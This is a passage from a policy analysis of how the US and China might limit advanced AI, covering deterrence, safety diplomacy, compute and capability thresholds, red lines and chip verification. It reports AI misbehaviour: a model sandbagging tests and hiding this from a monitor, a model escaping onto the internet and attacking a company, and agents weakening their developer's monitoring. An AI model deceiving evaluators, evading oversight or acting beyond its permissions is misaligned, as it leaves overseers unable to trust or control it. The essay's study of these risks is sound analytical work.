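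Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion" as the trigger, by which they mean AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could get there in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war, and MIRI makes the same objection. Events in 2026 support it. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, whereas at Google DeepMind people still had a hand in most code changes. Both companies' work would be permitted, since the trigger excludes research that AI merely assists. Nobody has said how much of the human contribution would have to disappear before another government should act.

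Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is much easier to notice than the gradual automation of a laboratory. The example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 gave a similar warning, so China might risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American data centre. Its leaders could decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

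Rivals would also have no chance to respond if full automation led to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier triggers if those projections proved wrong. MIRI would set the trigger much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. Deterrence would then enforce something close to MIRI's own draft treaty.

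Even a well-defined limit is useless if neither side can tell when the other has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons why this would be hard to detect. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost relatively little to build. Progress may also come in bursts, and in many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Missing a real breakthrough could be worse, and fear of doing so would push both sides to strike early.

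Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge these dangers but attribute them to the race itself, since states would spy on and threaten each other with or without a doctrine. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat, but needs a believable threat to obtain inspections. Ordinary espionage eases this problem by giving states some information before any inspections take place. However, Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, in which case China would start out knowing much more about its rival than the United States would.

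The last difficulty is that sabotage might not achieve much. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster, a training run of 100 days would take about 112. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild, move its work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer for now, which is that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper suggested that if this changed, states might agree to keep their computing centralised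 anyway. Such an agreement would itself limit how people may build AI.

RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state may as well ignore the threat of sabotage, since at worst it loses the programme it would have given up anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could escalate beyond the programme, that protecting against it is expensive, and that even a state that carries on may choose less alarming methods. They say MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful. They concede that only its minimal forms can do without new treaties, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Deterrence is therefore an alternative to binding limits only in the forms its supporters consider less stable.

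### Safety in parallel

Another group would avoid threats and pursue more modest diplomatic goals. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks from its own systems because its security requires it, whatever the other does.

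The two governments would also exchange some of what they learn. They might warn each other of new threats and compare methods of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Independent experts could discuss less sensitive matters in unofficial meetings. Some methods of testing for an ability also help people build it, so officials would have to weigh each exchange. Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes models 25% safer and 2% more capable.

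The United States would bring more experience of technical safety research, and China would bring four years of detailed regulation. Chinese developers have to register and test their models, and Sheehan reports that this hasn't dramatically slowed innovation. He doesn't think Americans should copy China's controls on speech, but thinks they could learn from how China administers its rules. This is useful evidence that a state can regulate AI alone without ruining its industry. But China's early rules were mainly about online information, so they provide little evidence of how limiting what models can do would affect the industry.

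Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other. An American official can't rely on Beijing's assurance that it takes a risk seriously, but can often tell from a long technical conversation whether anyone there has thought hard about it. Without such contact, each government will tend to assume that the other is racing recklessly. Sheehan would walk away from talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser American chip export controls, because safety work done half-heartedly as a concession wouldn't make AI safe.

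In the Brookings Institution paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's framework and propose a narrow agenda. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and AI errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Each side would show the other how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, and could call the other between meetings if something urgent happened. The agenda would exclude export controls, China's access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing its own models.

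MacCarthy and Schonander object to treating talks between the United States and China as arms control. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI and, to a lesser degree, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire and Triolo are asking for too much too soon, and that red lines might come up after years of building confidence. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted this for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

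Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons benefits a state even if its rival does nothing, and so does testing whether AI models give dangerous help with pathogens. Halting a training run is different, because a state that does so alone may fall behind. Parallel action can therefore reduce accidents and misuse, but if safety ever requires the leading developers to slow down, neither government has much reason to go first. The talks could still prepare for a slowdown, since a test that both governments already use would be a good starting point for a shared limit.

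### The lead over China

In Washington, a common objection to limits is that they would give away the American lead. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traced this outlook to four assumptions: that competition with China matters more than anything else, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that control of advanced chips is America's great advantage. Anyone who accepts all four will think a shared limit gives up a race the United States could win.

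In 2025, Farrell doubted that AGI was close and thought officials overestimated their ability to control future technologies. He also noticed that Schmidt, who had done more than anyone to spread the outlook, was backing away from it. In an article with Selina Xu that year, Schmidt warned that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China in using existing AI.

The discoveries of 2026 make very capable AI look closer, but they don't show that the first state to have it will win. A lead of six months, Schmidt's latest estimate, is decisive only if it grows or if the leader uses it to do something irreversible. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a lead could become decisive, so they want rivals to prevent any state from seeking one. A government that announces it is racing for a permanent advantage gives its rival the strongest motive for sabotage.

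President Donald Trump said much the same thing at the United Nations in September 2026: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, 2026). Super intelligence is his administration's new name for AI in general. On 14 September he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). His tone then softened, and on 4 October he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation"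 (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

His administration has intervened when it saw a threat to national security. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from everyone. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still allowed only approved American users to have the more capable Mythos 5. An executive order had also created a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models for their "geostrategic value". These measures affect who may use a model and how companies manage its risks, but they do not limit what American companies may build.

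A verified limit that bound China equally might satisfy the condition Trump set in early November, because it wouldn't leave the United States far behind. It is harder to reconcile with his 19 November statement, unless he meant only rules that burden American companies. Neither remark, as reported, was about a limit that both countries would accept and verify.

Limits would also delay defensive discoveries like that of HAWK's weakness. In another example, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company started Project Glasswing, which by July was helping 150 organisations in 15 countries to protect themselves. Supporters of a ban can reply that without such models, far fewer people would be able to find these flaws. How much a limit reduces safety therefore depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws without AI.

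### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that a decisive jump is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to bring great changes, but slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They think drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

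The journalist Derek Thompson accepted most of their economic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) but not their view of the risks. He argued that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. He also thought AI was unlike earlier technologies because its makers can't foresee all its abilities, and concluded that governments might be justified in banning the sale of dangerous models.

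Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an intervention is extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens the makers of a tool instead of those who misuse it, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the better its justification should be. The limits in the previous two sections would have at least the first two.

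They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was very costly but partly enforceable, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license new models and restrict open weights, and it might need similar controls on the next powerful digital technology. A single discovery that made training cheaper could then defeat the whole system, exposing a society that had neglected its other defences.

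They would invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is software that automatically searches other software for flaws. It has worked on a superhuman scale for years, anyone can download it, and it has become a standard tool for defenders. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that the transition may be rough, that restricting the strongest models might help for a short time, and that the US government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires.

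Researchers at RAND apply a similar idea to war. A state that could survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to panic about one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

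The claim that AI has no physical bottleneck conflicts with Plan A, which relies on the small number of chip factories. Both can be partly right, because controlling the factories could limit the largest projects' computing power but wouldn't stop the abilities of last year's best model from becoming cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore make a good case against trying to keep AI from criminals indefinitely, but a weaker one against a ceiling on a few enormous projects. Also, most of the defences they recommend are meant to counter misuse by people. Screening DNA orders would help against some rogue AI systems too, but it wouldn't keep such a system under its developer's control.

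### The normal-technology view after 2026

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The proofs of 2026 don't refute the first claim, because a proof doesn't require customers or factories, and the economy can stay much the same after the Riemann hypothesis is resolved. They are harder to reconcile with strict speed limits, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

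The evidence on resilience, which requires quick warnings, is mixed. HAWK's designers got a warning in time, but nobody told the Australian government about the Medicare breach for about three months.

AI research is the most important test. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, that means AI added nearly ten months of progress to the year. Salvaggio gives reasons for caution: METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the figure, Anthropic had commissioned the report shortly before selling its shares to the public, and the company redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier. But if METR is even roughly right, AI assistance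 is already speeding up AI development considerably at one leading company.

Narayanan's latest reply, a Substack note from September 2026 or earlier, predates METR's estimate and the Riemann proof. It discusses an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI can do at various levels of autonomy, which still showed 0% at the highest level, full autonomy. Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI does not automate the whole process, and that automation does not necessarily speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. When AI began to write nearly all the code at many software companies, they shipped products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects the same in research, where people will do the work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over.

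Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it allows people to stay in control. That could change, he writes, if AI improved itself in a closed loop without them, and he considers this loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence. His position is surprisingly close to that of Hendrycks, who would treat such a loop as grounds for sabotage. Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of drastic AI policy, still expects no sudden explosion and has not endorsed a treaty, but he now accepts that there is something worth regulating before it causes harm.

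### What would count against each view

Hendrycks and Khoja have made their position hard to refute by saying deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. But deterrence depends on rivals being able to detect fully automated AI research and disrupt it in time. If a state completed such a project before its rivals noticed, or protected one so well that only a missile could stop it, Hendrycks and Khoja would have to admit the threat had failed. Their prediction would also fail if a state openly automated its AI research and no rival reacted. MIRI already asks why states have not gone beyond export controls to stop each other's progress.

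Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. The clearest sign of insufficiency would be both governments failing to adopt a precaution that experts in both countries recommended, because each feared falling behind. MacCarthy and Schonander expect regular contact to build confidence, so years of meetings that produced no shared understanding of any risk would be evidence against their view.

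The case for protecting the American lead depends on whether the lead lasts and what it brings. If Chinese developers keep catching up within months despite the chip controls, and the leader gains nothing permanent in the meantime, the United States would give up much less by accepting a mutual limit than defenders of the lead suppose. Trump's condition about falling far behind China implies a similar test, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him to accept robust regulation.

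Narayanan and Kapoor included predictions in their original essay to test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Narayanan expects that even if AI automated all research tasks, people would still have essential work and progress would not jump suddenly. He would be wrong if progress did jump at that point, or if a laboratory removed its people and then improved its models faster. The case for resilience would be weaker if attackers using AI kept defeating well-funded defenders who had the same tools. If open-weight models fell years behind the best closed ones, restricting access would gain much more time than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

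## Whether a limit can be defined so that both sides recognise a breach

Narayanan, Hendrycks and Khoja all see AI that improves itself without people as a reason to act, but none has explained how an inspector would distinguish it from a laboratory where people use very good software. Rival governments need a definition that leads them to the same answer, because each will suspect the other of interpreting a vague one to its own advantage.

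A limit can apply to the computation used to train a model, to what the model can do in tests, to what it does when it runs, or to what people use it for. The table compares these four.

| What the limit applies to | Can officials measure it beforehand? | Does it follow the danger? | How easy is evasion? | How fast does it age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the number of chips and the running time | Loosely | Fairly easy without breaking the rule, through better algorithms or more computing after training | Fast: the same cap permits about three times as much each year |
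| Tested capability | Only once the model exists | Closely, if the test resembles the danger | Fairly easy for a developer who wants a low score | The definition lasts, but the tests soon become too easy |
| Forbidden behaviour | No, it shows only when it happens | Closely | Easy if outsiders can't see the records | Slowly |
| Forbidden use | No | Closely for misuse, hardly at all for loss of control | Easy, because legal work often looks the same | Very slowly |

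### Training compute

Governments like compute as a measure because they can calculate it in advance. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished in July, describes a rough consensus forming. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point for high-performance systems, a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same figure, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. It is encouraging that Chinese and American drafters chose nearly the same number, but they are using it to decide which systems deserve closer scrutiny. A government gives up far less by agreeing to examine models above that threshold than by agreeing not to build them.

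A fixed cap on training computation becomes more permissive over time because better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In *AI software progress*, the research group Epoch AI calls this algorithmic progress. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *n* years is equivalent to *C* × *g*ⁿ FLOP at the original efficiency. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, and efficiency triples each year, then after three years developers could stay within the cap and build models that would have needed 10²⁴ × 3³, or 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP, when the states signed. That is 27 times the limit.

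A tripling is close to the usual estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, cites three estimates. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had guessed a factor of four. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition between sellers matters less, and divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a factor of three.

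MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the least compute yet used to train a model to each level of ability, and finds that this amount halves every two months. At that rate, the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would permit the equivalent of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP after three years. Some of this saving may come from training small models on the answers of large ones, which would be harder under an agreement that stopped anyone building larger models. But the figure measures how quickly followers catch up, and a cap meant to hold them back has to allow for that.

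States could lower the cap each year to offset gains in algorithmic efficiency. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3×10²³ after one year if efficiency tripled, or to 1.7×10²² if it rose sixtyfold. The two governments would have to agree on the rate of improvement, for which published estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and whichever side had the better algorithms would want the cap to fall more slowly.

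A compute cap would fail fastest just when AI began to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, and the cap would loosen as much in one year as it otherwise would in three.

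A cap on training doesn't count the computation developers use to run a model after training it. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and can work longer on harder questions. A program can also have a model attempt the same problem thousands of times and keep whichever attempt passes a check. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that advances in reasoning were already unlocking new abilities with less training than before. Under a complete freeze on training, the owner of 100,000 H100s could still use 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days to run an existing model. The same amount of computation would also achieve more each year. If the price decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured applied to cryptography, then a year later the $100,000 attack on HAWK would cost $10,000 to $20,000.

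A cap on all computation would close this gap, but it would restrict every commercial use of AI along with the dangerous ones. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose report the July opinion piece describes, instead proposes combining a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with evidence of what a system can do. It would review the band as algorithms improve.

### Tested capability

The most detailed limits on capability are in AI companies' own safety policies. The thresholds below for AI research automation come from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May was still the foundation of its approach.

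| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI abilities overall advance twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation | Much stronger security, records of all critical development work, outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
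| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security at about RAND's level 3 |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Security at about RAND's level 4 |

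If AI tripled the speed of a laboratory's progress, the laboratory would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one, and Google would have to decide whether a tripling is substantial. Even one company's wording can be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Five weeks later Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress itself, and twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

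The thresholds also give conflicting results for the present. METR estimated in November that AI had helped Anthropic to roughly double its rate of progress, which comes very close to the company's own definition. But the estimate is uncertain, and the definition also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so it remains unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In September, however, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable release until then, did not reach even the lower of its two thresholds. It seems likelier that the companies are measuring different things than that their models differ that much, though they may. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May, criticises the framework for not defining what would make a research scientist superhuman. It also points out that outside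 experts had tested an earlier OpenAI model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

A low score is weak evidence of low ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound, because longer runs, further training or different supporting software might bring out more ability. The outcome can also depend on how testers score refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological threats, well below the experts' 80%. It had declined to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

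Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought sometimes includes reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists awareness of testing among the limits on its safety results. If a high score would bring restrictions, a model that detected the test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether they could catch this, OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A second AI monitored the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging. When the testers also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. On a programming test it caught none. Astra hid its underperformance in these tests only when told to, but OpenAI concluded that if it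 ever tried to do this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Under a treaty, the developer might give that instruction itself. OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do, whereas a state close to a limit would want inspectors to see a low score and could train the model to produce one. For AI research, Google has better evidence than tests, which is how much AI has sped up its own work. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to try much harder than Google to automate such research. But a foreign inspector would have to rely on Google's account of its progress.

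Tests also sometimes overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a set of old browser vulnerabilities, and OpenAI suspected that it partly remembered them. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI has retired two other cyber tests that had become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a statistical method that puts models and tests of differing difficulty on one scale, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. A treaty could set its limit on such a scale and replace tests that stopped being useful.

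The hardest thing to agree on may be the burden of proof. In February Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. In July one of OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI still rated its newest model at the lower of its two levels for cyber risk, rather than the higher one, Critical. Peter Wildeford told Fortune that if this didn't count as Critical, the company needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) also reported the view that a more severe kind of flaw might be necessary. The wording of OpenAI's framework supports both readings, since it refers to flaws "of all severity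 levels" in "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI was later cautious about its next model, announcing that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability before it had finished establishing whether the model had it. A treaty would have to state whether a breach must be proved or whether doubt is enough. Proof may come too late, but if doubt is enough, either government could accuse the other almost at will.

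### Forbidden behaviour

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on a list of things AI should never do. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang hosted the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023. The first IDAIS statement, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), called for clear red lines, which it did not specify, and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies.

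The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, did. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** Systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts.
- **Power-seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
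- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

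Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) reported that Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Later that year, participants at a meeting in Venice described AI safety as a global public good, and in July 2025 a meeting in Shanghai addressed misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urged governments to reach an agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but left them to choose the lines.

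Only the line on power-seeking is purely about what a system does, although these lines are usually described as limits on behaviour. Three of the others forbid a system from *being able* to do something, so they are capability limits, with all the difficulties of testing. This wording allows people to act before an attack happens, but it also means that a company can cross a line without any incident, merely by training a better model.

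AI has most clearly crossed the line on cyberattacks. OpenAI says that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Such a system could surely cause serious financial loss. The sandbagging experiment is fairly good evidence that AI has also crossed the line on deception, if the ability to mislead is enough. The evidence on weapons is weaker. OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but calls this a precaution, and the model fell short on all four current tests of its ability to help design new threats. On power-seeking, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring in the autumn, but whether they increased their influence "unduly" is a matter of opinion.

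OpenAI put Astra on sale with additional safeguards, although the scientists' first statement would have required shutting it down. The company had signed no agreement to shut it down, and its safeguards may well be adequate. But the scientists wrote the Beijing lines as absolute prohibitions, while developers have treated similar thresholds as signals to add protection. Governments that adopted the lines would have to choose between these meanings, which would determine whether Astra is illegal or allowed with safeguards that make it more expensive to run.

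### Forbidden use

A limit on use prohibits certain purposes without restricting the model itself. The biological and chemical weapons conventions already work this way, because they forbid the weapons whatever tools people use to make them. Such a rule needs little updating as technology changes, and nobody has to predict what a model can do. It also appeals to rivals who won't restrict their own development. In May 2026, according to the piece that the Geneva Centre republished, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

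Rules on use are hard to enforce because purposes are hard to see. The researcher who attacked HAWK with Claude was helping to protect people from a faulty standard, but a spy could have made the same requests. An inspector reading the records could have told the two apart only by what happened to the result. Rules on use also do little about a system that causes harm when nobody asked it to, as in the Medicare breach. Such rules are better suited to dangers that both governments fear from third parties than to dangers they fear from each other.

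### A hard case: a person approves every step

Suppose an AI system improves the method for training its successor. It proposes each change, runs the experiments and interprets them, and a person approves each step before the system continues. This is fairly close to current practice. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

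A compute cap would probably permit a project to develop a better training method and use it to train a successor. Experiments on training methods can be small, and the successor's training run would be legal as long as it stayed under the cap. A method three times as efficient would benefit the successor as much as tripling the cap.

The companies' thresholds would depend on the system's ability or speed, not on the person's approval. If the system could replace the research staff, it would cross Anthropic's threshold even if people still signed off on its work. If it sped up progress by only 30% and couldn't work without the staff, it would cross neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's higher one, and probably not Google's.

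The Beijing line on self-improvement can reasonably be read in at least three ways. One government could say that a person approved every step, so there was no breach. Its rival could reply that the line requires approval *and assistance*, and that clicking a button is not assistance. A stricter reader would say that the line concerns what a system is able to do, so there is a breach if the system could have continued without the person.

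A rule on use could forbid anyone to use AI to design better AI. That would clearly cover AI systems that do this work on their own, but it would also forbid the programming assistants that now write most of the code at leading laboratories. If the rule forbade only *unsupervised* use, the two sides would argue about what counts as supervision.

Most of this disagreement comes down to how much faster the AI makes the research, and whether the person's approval ever changes anything. Inspectors could measure the first with a controlled trial. They would randomly assign similar research projects to people working without AI, to AI with a person approving each step, and to AI alone, all with the same computing budget, and compare the resulting models on a common scale. If people needed twelve months to achieve a given improvement and the AI needed four with or without approval, AI would have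 tripled the speed and the person would have contributed nothing to that gain. If the AI needed four months with approval but eight alone, the person would still be doing important work.

Approval could still be a valuable safeguard even if it added nothing to the speed, so inspectors would also need to measure how well the reviewer catches harmful proposals. They could mix some in with the real ones, such as a change to the training data that would make the successor harder to monitor, and count how many the reviewer rejected. Rejecting 95 out of 100 would show real control, but if the reviewer caught only five, the approval would be a formality. The two governments could then agree in advance on the numbers that define a breach, such as a doubling of speed or a reviewer missing more than one harmful proposal in ten.

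TasteVal already compares AI with human researchers, but on projects of only forty chip-hours, and results at that scale may not hold for a whole laboratory. A larger trial would mean letting AI do research alone, which the limit might forbid, so it would have to take place in a closed facility that both governments monitor. The human baseline will become less reliable as researchers lose practice working without AI, so governments that want to use this measurement have reason to establish the baseline soon.

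## Whether compliance can be checked

Inspectors can run trials like these only on systems they know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement could lie about what its declared data centres were doing, or build one and never declare it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that inspectors would have to confirm: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips. A state that cheats will exploit whichever claim is hardest to confirm, so the scheme is about as secure as its weakest check. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computing.

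### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest part to check because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins processor and memory. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Inspectors at these sites could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If inspectors lost track of chips, governments could halt production.

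This method misses chips stolen in transit and chips that left the factory before the inspectors arrived. A secret factory is a smaller worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think the process of making leading AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build one today.

Only parts of a joint tracking system exist so far. According to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration required chipmakers in January 2026 to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy on selling certain chips to China. These are American rules for American products, and an agreement would also have to cover Chinese factories such as SMIC's, which only China can open to inspectors.

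Tracking would leave out phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than phones or laptops.

### Finding the chips that already exist

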